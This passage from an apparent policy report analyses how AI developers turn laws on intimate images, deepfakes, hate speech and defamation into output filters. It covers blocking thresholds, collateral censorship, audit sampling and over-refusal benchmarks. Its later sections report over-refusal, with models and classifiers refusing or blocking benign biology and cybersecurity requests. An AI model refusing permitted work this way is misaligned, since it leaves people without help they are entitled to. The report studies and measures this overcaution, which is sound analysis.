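Intimate images fall between these cases, and experts have disagreed about them. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham, objected that Ofcom's draft guidance expected services to examine each post of such an image afresh, which she called unduly restrictive. The current guidance partly meets her objection, because its examples of illegal content include a repost of an image that the service has already judged illegal. If nothing suggests that the original poster obtained consent, the service may infer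 that later sharers had no reasonable belief in consent either.

Offences that depend on falsehood are harder to turn into a rule. A fake recording in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, appeared to make inflammatory remarks about Remembrance Day spread widely among far-right groups. The Metropolitan Police concluded that it was not a criminal offence, but Good Law Practice (GLP) still instructed a barrister to advise on the wider question of whether existing criminal law could deal with political deepfakes. The British offence of false communications requires the sender to know that the message is false and to intend non-trivial harm to its likely audience, so a perfect deepfake detector would not have settled the matter.

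These differences are why a single classifier cannot treat all the subjects alike. The inputs differ, to begin with: a copyright check needs a library of protected works, a threat check needs the conversation, and a check for worsened nudity needs the original photograph. The scores also mean different things. For any blocking rule, precision is the product of two shares:

*precision = share of blocked items that meet the visible elements × share of those that also meet the hidden ones*

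Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier is right about the visible elements of an offence in 95% of the items it blocks, whatever the subject. If the hidden elements are also present in 98% of the child abuse images it identifies correctly, precision is about 93%. If consent is missing in 70% of the intimate images, precision is about 67%. If 20% of the damaging claims about named people are false and otherwise unlawful, precision for defamation is 19%. Better training on the same inputs can raise only the 95% figure. To raise the share of items in which the hidden elements are present, the company has to obtain more information or write a different rule.

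### One worldwide rule or a rule for each country

The sorting is harder because countries define the offences differently. Even Britain and the EU, which have similar aims here, define "intimate" differently. The British sharing offence includes images of a person whose breasts, buttocks or genitals are covered only by underwear, and of a person using the toilet. An edit that puts a clothed woman in opaque underwear therefore meets the British definition but not the narrower one in the EU's ban on AI systems.

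The laws also differ in when an offence occurs. According to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), it has been an offence in Britain since 6 February 2026 to create or request a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody ever shares it. A developer can't see whether a user will share an image, but under this rule it doesn't need to, because the request itself may be a crime.

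Section 99 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made, adapted or supplied for that use. A nudify app plainly meets this test and a general photo editor probably doesn't, though an editor that became notorious for such images might be a closer case. The supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent, whereas under section 192 a service has to infer whether a user has a defence.

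A developer could write separate rules for each country and so block less. But it would have to track every change in the law and know where its users are, and a user's location does not always determine which country's law applies. Under the Online Safety Act, as Ofcom reads it, someone abroad who uses a foreign service to harass another person abroad may still generate illegal content. The alternative is one worldwide rule, but if it combines every country's prohibitions, the most restrictive government effectively decides what everyone else may generate.

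Most companies therefore include the legal tests in a broader content policy of their own. In its 2023 consultation, Ofcom expected many services to do this, or to combine it with the legal test. Under its current guidance, a service need not separately judge whether content is illegal in order to remove it, provided its terms prohibit more than the law does and it applies them properly. Terms that prohibit less than the law does would not comply. Ofcom cannot compel a company to carry lawful content, though it encourages companies to consider the effect on users' expression.

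A rule such as "No realistic nude edits of real people" can be applied without assessing consent, belief in consent, intention or any defence, and it restricts lawful users only slightly. A hate speech rule this simple would restrict them much more. "No abusive language about religious groups" would be easy to enforce, but it would also block lawful requests from novelists, historians and people asking what an insult means. A sensible developer would use one worldwide rule for sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, keep country-specific rules for political and religious speech, and consider most defamation questions only when someone complains with evidence.

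### Can a language model match content to the law?

Research on hate speech suggests breaking an offence into its elements rather than asking a language model directly whether a post is illegal, even though the model, unlike an ordinary classifier, can read a statute and explain its reasoning. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) divided the EU's minimum definition into smaller questions, such as whether a post targets a protected group and what it does to that group. Laypeople could answer these consistently, and models trained on the separate questions did better than models that predicted in one step whether a post was punishable.

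*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tested whether language models could recognise incitement to hatred, a crime under German law. The models were given legal material at different levels of abstraction, from constitutional principles to case law, and performed well below legal experts at every level. Models given only abstract principles often contradicted themselves. Those given concrete legal knowledge recognised the target group reasonably well but struggled to classify the conduct. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap with experts, but the difficulty with conduct makes sense, because identifying a group takes less context than deciding whether someone is inciting hatred against it.

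Reviewers will often use a model's advice rather than let the model decide, and the form of that advice matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts under the Digital Services Act. Each participant saw a feed of twelve posts, ten harmless and two illegal under German law. The illegal posts concerned banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to choose the legal provision that applied and explain why.

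One group of 150 worked without AI. Another received a single suggested provision with a short justification. The remaining 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For each participant with AI help, the advice was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

| Form of AI advice | Correct provision when advice was right | Correct provision when advice was wrong | Median decision time when advice was right |
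|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The balanced arguments helped greatly when the advice was wrong, and the difference when it was right was small enough to be chance. Taking the four percentages at face value, the single suggestion gives better results overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The most damaging errors were those where the AI proposed a closely related but incorrect provision. An irrelevant provision misled people much less, presumably because they could see that something was wrong.

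Neither form of advice reliably improved people's written explanations compared with working alone. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people who saw balanced arguments still chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

The experiment measures how people respond to planted errors, so it doesn't show how accurately the model judges what is lawful. It also reveals little about wrongful blocks, because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded participants who reported harmless posts. Its cases were also cleaner than those in everyday moderation. The researchers built them from German court decisions, used ChatGPT to turn them into fictional posts, and had two team members check them. For material like the Khan recording, where lawyers and police may disagree, a company would first have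 to decide whose answer counts as correct.

### The photograph, element by element

Suppose someone in the EU uploads a picture like the South Carolina photograph, of a fully clothed woman, to a public photo editor and types "Remove her clothes". One resulting picture would not by itself break the European ban, but the developer still needs a rule for this request. The table applies the EU's definition to it.

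| Element | What this request shows | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic image | The edit would keep a photographed face and add a lifelike body | Treat as met |
| Identifiable real person | Her face is visible, but the system does not know her name | Presume that a photographed face belongs to a real, identifiable person |
| Intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | The words predict nudity | Check the request, then the finished image |
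| More exposure than before | She is clothed in the original | Compare the output with the upload |
| No valid consent | Nothing | Presume no consent unless the service holds proof from her |
| Medical exception | Nothing suggests treatment or diagnosis | Presume that it does not apply in a public editor |

The system should first check whether the person might be under 18. If so, the separate ban on child sexual abuse material applies. The exemption for edits that leave exposure unchanged applies only to the ban on intimate material, so a developer cannot rely on it when a user wants to brighten an abuse image.

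The rule needs to presume that a woman in an uploaded image is real, because the system can't reliably tell a real person from a computer-generated one. A nude edit of a computer-generated woman would be lawful under this ban, but refusing it does little harm. A photograph that doesn't show the woman's head is more difficult, because a tattoo or a familiar bedroom might identify her only to people who know her. A cautious developer would treat any photographed body as identifiable.

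The user may add that the woman is his wife and has agreed, but his word is no substitute for her own explicit consent. If she is the user, she may well have given it, but the system can't verify who is typing. It could ask for a live picture of her face, but the developer of a general photo editor has little reason to collect such sensitive data for a feature it doesn't want to offer.

The instruction to reviewers and classifiers could then read:

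> Refuse the edit if the upload appears to show a real adult and the result would be a lifelike image that exposes more of their intimate parts, or adds or changes sexually explicit activity. Ignore the user's statements about consent. If the person may be under 18, apply the child abuse rule instead.

A developer can test the rule by making small changes to the request. "Remove her coat" should be allowed, although a filter that blocks the phrase "remove her" would stop it. Requests for a nude cartoon or a bikini should also be allowed, since the ban covers neither. "Put her in underwear" meets only the British definition, so a developer that wants one rule for both places has to add underwear to the instruction, which will then block some edits that the EU allows. It will also block a woman's own request to see herself in new lingerie.

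## Setting the threshold for blocking

A classifier applying that instruction produces a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks an output. A lower threshold catches more unlawful outputs but also blocks more lawful ones. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the developer does not bear all of that harm.

### The cheapest threshold

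Suppose an output has a probability p of being unlawful. Let C_block be the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the company blocks the output, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block, because blocking is a mistake only when the output is lawful. If the company delivers it, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_block, which rearranges to:

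*Block if p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)*

If a wrongful block costs the company 1 and a miss costs it 99, the threshold is 1%. The company then saves money by blocking an output with a 2% chance of being unlawful, even though that output is almost certainly lawful. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged (LMU Munich teaching slides).

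The formula requires a true probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't one. A classifier trained on equal numbers of lawful and unlawful examples will badly overstate the risk if only one real request in a thousand is unlawful. The developer therefore has to check what share of outputs with a given score are unlawful. The developer could instead build the costs into the training data by changing the mix of examples, but Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that this has little effect on the classifiers some standard methods produce. Setting the threshold after training also lets the developer adjust it when the law changes.

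The probability must also allow for elements that the classifier can't see, such as a lack of consent.

### The company's costs and everyone else's

Like a host under notice and takedown, a developer usually risks more by missing an unlawful output than by blocking a lawful one. For society, however, the loss from a wrongful block is the output's value to the user and anyone else who would have read or seen it, while the loss from a miss is the harm to the victim. A fine is not a loss to society as a whole, because it only moves money from the company to the state.

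Suppose, again with invented figures, that society loses 10 from each wrongful block and 90 from each miss. Society's threshold is then 10%, ten times the company's. If 1,000 outputs each have a 4% chance of being unlawful, about 960 are lawful and 40 are not. The company loses 960 if it blocks them all and 3,960 if it delivers them. Society loses 9,600 if the company blocks them all and 3,600 if it delivers them. The company therefore blocks them all, although delivering them would be better for society.

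The gap between the company's threshold and society's varies by offence, and for some offences the company's is higher. If failing to block child abuse imagery harms society 999 times as much as a wrongful block, society's threshold is 0.1%, and a company that blocks only at 1% or above is not cautious enough. For an accusation of corporate wrongdoing that may be either defamatory or true, the two mistakes might be equally harmful. Society's threshold would then be 50%, and a company that used 1% would be far too strict with whistleblowers.

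### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars described this problem long before generative AI. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, explains that "collateral censorship" occurs when a state targets one party to control what another party says. He credits the term to law professor Michael Meyerson, who used it in 1995.

*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) explains the effect in terms much like the formula's. One more customer brings an internet company very little revenue, so a threatened penalty can easily outweigh it. Kreimer adds that a company may drop a risky customer as a kind of insurance, even when the expected penalty is no larger than the expected income. In the formula, that caution has the same effect as a higher C_miss.

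Any law against defamation makes some people keep quiet, but Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argued that collateral censorship is worse than this ordinary self-censorship. A speaker usually knows the facts and gains something from speaking, such as reputation, revenge or the satisfaction of warning others. The company carrying the speech knows less and gains none of these things. Its advertising revenue hardly depends on any single post, so it loses little or nothing by removing one. It will therefore suppress material that the speaker would have risked publishing.

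An AI developer does not fit this account neatly, because its own system composes the output. Balkin sees no special problem when a newspaper answers for its reporters, since the law assumes a publisher has an interest in defending what it edits and publishes. But a developer has no such interest in defending one picture among millions, even if a court decides the picture is the developer's own speech. Its incentives are closer to those of Wu's message board than to a newspaper's.

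Some supporters of liability reply that a company that blocks too much will lose customers. This is more plausible for chatbots than it was for message boards, because users usually notice a refusal and can try a competitor. The threat of losing customers is less effective if every competitor faces the same penalties, and it doesn't help people who would have read the blocked text but never learn that it could have existed.

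### How penalties and revenue move the threshold

Under Minnesota's 2026 law against nudification technology, a company could face a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful use, and the people depicted can also sue for damages (MPR News, 2026). If a wrongful block costs the company $1 and it expects to pay the full penalty for every miss, the penalty would lower its threshold to about 0.0002%, or two in a million.

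xAI sued to stop the law days before it was due to take effect. The company accepts the state's interest in preventing non-consensual nude images but, according to Fortune (2026), argues that the law also bans many images that the US constitution protects. Its lawyers calculated that 100,000 prohibited images could cost a company $50 billion, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* reports. The state replied that xAI's main alleged injury was financial.

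The courts have disagreed about whether to suspend the law while the case continues. A federal appeals court put it on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. In September the trial court again refused to block it. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply" towards the state. That weighing is reasonable for fake nudes of real people, but not for every kind of speech.

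However, companies rarely expect to pay for every miss, so the threshold depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If one miss in 1,000 leads to the $500,000 penalty, the expected cost of a miss is $500 and the threshold rises to about 0.2%. If only one in 100,000 does, the expected cost is $5 and the threshold is about 17%. Few people see the output of a private chat, so the same developer could be too cautious about public replies and too lax about private ones.

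Revenue, like weak enforcement, reduces a company's incentive to block outputs. The company earns income from the outputs it delivers, whether or not they are lawful. If the income from an unlawful output exceeds the expected penalty, the company has no financial reason to block it, even if it knows the output is unlawful.

Meta's handling of fraudulent advertisers is similar to this case. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the two reporters' 2025 articles, which draw on internal Meta documents. The documents show that Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the formula, a 95% threshold means that Meta treated a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place.

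Banning an advertiser is harsher than refusing one advertisement, which justifies some of that caution. But money seems to have mattered too. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, and it expected penalties of up to $1 billion. In early 2025, according to the documents, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta's spokesman said this figure was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view.

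### Ten million requests a day

The threshold applies to each output separately, but its effects are easier to see across a whole service. Suppose a system receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are unlawful. A filter that catches 95% of the unlawful requests and blocks 1% of the lawful ones would block 9,500 requests correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

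The table compares this filter with three alternatives, using the same invented costs of 1 and 99 for the company and 10 and 90 for society.

| Filter | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Precision | Daily cost to company | Daily cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, blocks 1% of lawful requests | 9,500 | 99,900 | 500 | 9% | 149,400 | 1,044,000 |
| Same filter, higher threshold: catches 80%, blocks 0.1% | 8,000 | 9,990 | 2,000 | 44% | 207,990 | 279,900 |
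| Better classifier: catches 95%, blocks 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 500 | 49% | 59,490 | 144,900 |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | – | 990,000 | 900,000 |

Even the better classifier is wrong about half the time when it blocks, because so few outputs are unlawful. Until the company has such a classifier, it can reduce wrongful blocks only by raising the threshold, which lets more unlawful material through. That would hurt the company but benefit society a great deal. At these costs, society would be better off with no filter than with the first classifier.

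That last result depends on the offence. With the weights suggested for child abuse imagery, 1 for a wrongful block and 999 for a miss, the total harm is about 600,000 a day with the first filter and nearly 10 million with no filter. Neither the filter's 9% precision nor its 95% catch rate is therefore enough on its own to show whether it should be used.

### Between allowing and blocking

A developer can do something other than block or deliver a doubtful output, such as send it to a human reviewer, but each alternative costs something, and a company that loses little from wrongful blocks has little reason to use one. In the earlier example of an output with a 4% chance of being unlawful, blocking costs the company 0.96 on average, so it would not pay more than that even for a perfect human review. Without a review, the lowest-cost choice for society is to deliver the output, at an average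 cost of 3.6, so society would gain from any perfect review that cost less than 3.6. If a review costs 2, the company will block the output even though society would gain from the review.

Human review is expensive at this scale. Each day, 91,410 requests fall between the first filter's lower and higher thresholds, and 1,500 of them, or about one in 61, are unlawful. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, participants who saw a single correct AI suggestion took a median of 204 seconds to decide. At that speed, the developer would need about 650 people working eight hours every day, and at 30 seconds per request it would need about 95. Users would also have to wait, and strangers would read their private requests. Reviewers add little when lawfulness depends on consent, because they, like the filter, can't tell whether it was given.

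Asking the user for context takes much less effort, but people can lie. Suppose the system asks whether a threatening letter is for a novel, and every lawful user says yes, and so do 90% of the unlawful ones. A yes then lowers the probability that the letter is unlawful from 4% to only 3.6%. Questions help more when the user has to supply something the developer can check, such as a licence for a copyrighted picture.

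For intimate images, the developer needs consent from the person depicted, not from the user. AlgorithmWatch (2026) proposed making consent requests mandatory whenever a system depicts a real person. This could prevent serious harm from sexual images, but it might be too burdensome for something like a birthday card with a colleague's face on it. The developer would also have to contact people who may not be its customers and store proof of who they are.

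A partial answer gives the user only the part of their request that is clearly lawful. The system could change the background of a holiday photograph but leave the clothes unchanged, or explain a racist slogan without writing new ones. This reduces the harm from both blocking lawful output and allowing unlawful output, though the user may not get what they needed. The system should make clear what it has left out, or the user may think the answer is complete.

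The developer can also deliver the output, log it, and look later for patterns of abuse. Lawful users then get what they asked for but lose some privacy. This suits material that becomes harmful only if the user sends it to someone, such as a threat. It doesn't suit child abuse imagery, because creating the image is already harmful. Under the EU's ban, a developer must correct any misuse it observes, so a company that fears this duty may prefer not to look for misuse.

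Meta's documents describe another intermediate measure: when the company suspected fraud but was less than 95% certain, it charged the advertiser more in its auctions. Meta said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But it earned more from each suspicious advertisement it sold, which is a good reason to be wary of intermediate measures that let a company charge more when it is unsure.

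### Would penalties for systemic failure remove the bias?

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that much of this argument concerns laws like Minnesota's, which penalise each violation, while the European ban penalises inadequate safeguards. Wu's theory gives them some support. He thought collateral censorship was not the problem when a liability is aimed specifically at the intermediary and would make no sense for the original speaker, and a duty to maintain adequate safeguards is that kind of liability.

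The reply is partly right. If the law stated exactly how many misses it allowed, a company comfortably within the limit would have no legal reason to block more. It could raise its threshold until it only just complied.

But the EU has set no such number, so every additional miss slightly increases the risk that a regulator will find the safeguards inadequate. Suppose a company believes that 1,000 extra misses a year would raise its chance of a €35 million fine by one percentage point. Each extra miss then adds €350 in expected fines. If a wrongful block costs the company €1, its threshold is about 0.3%. That is far higher than two in a million but still very low.

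Individual misses also matter as evidence. One published image may show that others can reproduce the result, and a report of misuse can trigger the duty to correct it. The European Union says in recital 12 that safeguards should sufficiently reduce the likelihood of forbidden material "in each specific case". If "case" means each output rather than each system, the test comes closer to penalizing single misses. A victim can also sue over one picture, whatever the regulator decides.

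Wu's argument is also too narrow to support this reply. He was explaining when intermediaries should not have immunity, and he accepted that other rules, including constitutional ones, might still limit their liability. A law written specially for AI developers can still be lopsided if it penalises them for failing to block unlawful outputs but not for blocking lawful ones.

Legislators could correct the company's threshold by reducing what a miss costs it. If a miss cost the company 9 instead of 99, and a wrongful block still cost it 1, its threshold would match society's 10%. But the company would then have too little reason to improve its classifier. An improvement that cut misses from 500 a day to 100 would save society 36,000 a day but the company only 3,600.

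The better correction is to make wrongful blocks more expensive. If a wrongful block cost the company 10 and a miss cost it 90, the company would have the right threshold and incentive to improve. China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals is a crude version of this, although the state also decides which answers are acceptable. Any such limit works only if someone can count the wrongful blocks.

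## Testing how often the system is wrong

To learn how often its system is wrong, a developer has to sample the system's decisions at random and ask lawyers to judge the same items from scratch. Appeals and complaints can't be used to measure this, because they come only from people who notice a mistake and choose to report it.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The developer needs a sample of blocked items to find wrongful blocks and a sample of delivered items to find misses. Estimating either error rate requires both samples. The miss rate, for example, is the number of misses divided by all unlawful requests, including those the system caught. To estimate it, the developer has to scale the counts from each sample up to that sample's share of the traffic and combine them.

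When the system refuses a request, it produces no output for lawyers to judge. The developer can run the request again on a sealed copy of the system with the filters off and show the lawyers the result, unless producing it would be a crime. Image generators produce a different image each time, so one run may not be enough.

The developer then shuffles the two samples together and hides the system's scores and decisions, because lawyers who know that the system blocked an item may look for reasons why it was right. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, people who saw a single wrong suggestion from an AI chose the correct legal provision only 46% of the time.

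Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) describe a method for the labelling in *Doing Audits Right*. They designed it for audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it would work equally well for AI outputs. The auditors first write a codebook for each kind of risk, listing the relevant legal provisions. At least two people then label every item independently, and a panel of experts settles their disagreements.

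The codebook also needs a "cannot tell" label, because lawyers who have only the system's information will not know whether the woman in a photograph consented. Suppose they judge 40% of blocked nude edits unlawful and 10% lawful, and cannot decide about the other 50%. The developer can then report only that between 10% and 60% of those blocks were wrongful.

Sekwenz and colleagues recommend measuring how far the two labellers agree, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

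*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two lawyers label 1,000 items and each calls 20 of them unlawful, but only five items are on both lists. They agree on 970 items, or 97%. If each had picked 20 items at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%, so kappa is only 0.23. Error rates based on such labels would mean little, because the lawyers do not share an idea of what is unlawful. The paper proposes this method but does not try it on real content, so how closely lawyers would agree in practice is unknown.

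### What a clean sample proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample contains no errors, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the upper limit on the error rate at the usual 95% confidence level. For large samples, this limit is about 3/n, so with no errors in 3,000 items, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

For rare offences, 0.1% is a lot. The invented service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are unlawful. Its higher-threshold filter blocks 8,000 of those, along with 9,990 lawful requests, and misses 2,000. A random sample of 3,000 delivered items has about a 55% chance of containing no misses. A developer who sees only that clean sample can't rule out nearly 10,000 misses a day, so for all the developer knows, the filter may be catching every unlawful request or fewer than half of them.

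Wrongful blocks, the error that European law does not penalise, are much easier to count. A sample of 1,000 blocked items would contain about 555 lawful ones, with a margin of error of three percentage points. That would put daily wrongful blocks between about 9,400 and 10,500.

Stratified sampling makes some misses easier to find. The developer divides the delivered items into groups by classifier score, samples each group separately, and weights each group's results by its size. In the invented service, 91,410 delivered requests scored just below the threshold, and 1,500 of them were unlawful. A sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about 49 misses, enough to estimate the group's total at between roughly 1,100 and 1,900.

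The other 500 misses are scattered among 9.9 million requests to which the classifier gave low scores. To show that the error rate there is below 0.01%, the developer would need to check about 30,000 of these requests and find no errors. In the German experiment, people who saw one correct suggestion took a median of 204 seconds per item. At that speed, two lawyers who each labeled all 30,000 requests would need 1,700 hours apiece.

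The lawyers' mistakes also matter more when unlawful items are rare. If a lawyer wrongly labels one in every 200 lawful items as unlawful, 3,000 delivered items will produce about 15 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one item that is actually unlawful. The panel should therefore re-examine every item that either lawyer labelled unlawful, even if both did.

### Results by offence, language and group

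An overall error rate can hide the fact that a filter works well in English and badly in Hungarian, but breaking the results down leaves few items in each group. If the developer divides 3,000 items evenly among six offences and the EU's 24 official languages, each combination gets about 21. Even if the developer finds no errors in those 21 items, the true error rate could still be 13%. The developer can sample more heavily where it expects problems or pool several months of results.

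Even deciding which language an item is in can be difficult. Sekwenz and colleagues describe a TikTok video with German text in the background, a French-speaking creator, hashtags in English and French, and an English description.

A developer that wants to find out whether its system wrongly blocks one ethnic or religious group more than another may need data that privacy law normally restricts. The European Union relaxed those restrictions in Regulation 2026/1744, which added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias that is likely to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. They may do so only if the processing is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete the personal data afterwards. The article expressly creates no duty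 to look for bias, so developers can choose not to check.

Error rates may also differ between users by design. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A single error rate for all users would hide how often the system wrongly refuses flagged users, some of whom the company will have flagged by mistake.

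### How platforms and auditors sample

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their own risks every year and undergo an independent audit. Auditors must justify the size of their samples and how they chose them. Sekwenz and colleagues examined 19 of the first risk assessments and audit reports and found that few explained their sampling well enough for anyone to repeat it.

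Snapchat did best among the platforms. It samples content at random every day to estimate how much of it breaks the company's terms or the law, and it reports a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error. If that margin means five percentage points, a sample of about 385 items would achieve it. That precision would be adequate for measuring a common policy violation but useless for an offence found in 0.1% of content.

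YouTube has people review random videos to estimate the share of violations that its systems have not detected, but its report did not give the sample size or explain how the company calculated the estimate. Meta mentioned "continuous testing" without further detail.

EY, which audited several of the platforms, typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 available, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. Deloitte tested 16 notices in its audit of the fashion retailer Zalando. Even if all 25 items in a sample pass, the true failure rate could still be 11%. Samples this small may be good enough for checking whether a company acknowledges complaints, because a broken procedure tends to fail often, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from them about rare unlawful outputs.

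Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish between sampling content before moderation and sampling it afterwards. The earlier sample shows what people try to post. The later one shows what other users see, but leaves out everything the platform has removed, rightly or wrongly. Outside researchers can usually draw only the later sample. Posts also keep disappearing from it, at about 2% a month over the first 18 months, according to one study the paper cites. Outsiders cannot draw either sample from private chats.

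### What refusal benchmarks count

Many published figures on needless refusals come from over-refusal benchmarks. These are fixed sets of prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" Researchers give the prompts to a model and count the refusals.

These prompts have labels like "safe", "benign" and "harmful", none of which means lawful or unlawful. A model can therefore get a perfect score and still refuse many lawful requests if the benchmark's makers left out lawful prompts they considered harmful, such as requests for advice on a dangerous diet.

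Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 prompts from a benchmark called OR-Bench and 214 from another called XSTest. A second language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) instead compared the opening of each response with a list of stock refusal phrases and ignored the rest. This method would count a response that began with an apology and then helped as a refusal, but could miss a polite evasion. By this measure, two models refused 1.33% and 1.86% of 913 OR-Bench prompts, a difference of about five prompts that could easily be chance.

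Some scores mix both kinds of error. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reported a single error rate over 250 benign and 200 harmful XSTest prompts, counting refusals of the benign prompts and full compliance with the harmful ones as errors. A model that answered everything would score 44% and one that refused everything would score 56%, so the score alone doesn't show which mistake a model tends to make.

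Results also depend on which part of the system researchers test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models score close to the maximum on the classic benchmarks. But on a harder set of OR-Bench prompts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. Testing the model alone would have missed almost three-quarters of these refusals.

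Models refuse benign prompts much more often in some specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones (95% interval 81.9% to 96.4%), and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% (30.1% to 54.3%). Each figure is based on 60 responses, which came from asking the same 12 prompts five times. A model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the intervals are too narrow.

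The researchers also varied how they framed the prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, benign or not, under four of the framings and 86.7% under a fifth. Whoever chooses the framing can therefore largely determine the result.

### False-refusal rates in system cards

Developers' own figures tend to be lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers prompts on sensitive subjects that it considers appropriate to answer. The prompts span 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the table shows how often each model refused them.

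| Model | Refusals through the API | Refusals on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic tested the model through the API, the connection that software developers use, without any standing instructions. On claude.ai, its consumer website, the model receives Anthropic's own instructions, some of them about safety. For Fable 5.1, those instructions raised the share of harmful requests handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%, but with them the model also refused about one benign request in 300.

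Anthropic reported the 0% refusal rate without an interval, and a sample with no refusals doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The corresponding figure for harmful requests has a margin of 0.73 percentage points, about what 3,600 independent responses would produce. If the benign test was of similar size, the true refusal rate could be as high as 0.08%, and the apparent lead over Opus 5 might not be real. Intervals for rare events can also include impossible values. Anthropic's older *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave a refusal rate of 0.08% plus or minus 0.09%, which extends below zero.

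The 2026 figures are low partly because Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. Outside testers who used Claude Fable 5 with its classifiers on got very different results. When the classifiers flag a request, the system may fall back to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

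Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users benefit from that, but the figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. It would be just as high if some of the requests the update let through were ones the classifier should stop.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic came closer to the sampling procedure described above. It sampled real traffic from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each system's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Using real traffic improves on a benchmark, although the sessions were graded by a model applying company policy rather than a lawyer applying the law.

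These numbers also go out of date quickly, because each new model or classifier needs a new test. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### When the test itself is a crime

A developer can't test its filters for child abuse imagery by switching them off and seeing what a refused request would have produced, because making the image can itself be a crime. Yet under the EU's ban, developers are expected to have safeguards that demonstrably work.

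The European Union addresses this conflict in recital 13 of Regulation 2026/1744. The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from a 2011 EU directive that requires member states to punish offences involving such material when committed "without right", meaning without legal justification. Under the recital, this defence includes legitimate red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, when it is done to check that the system complies with the ban.

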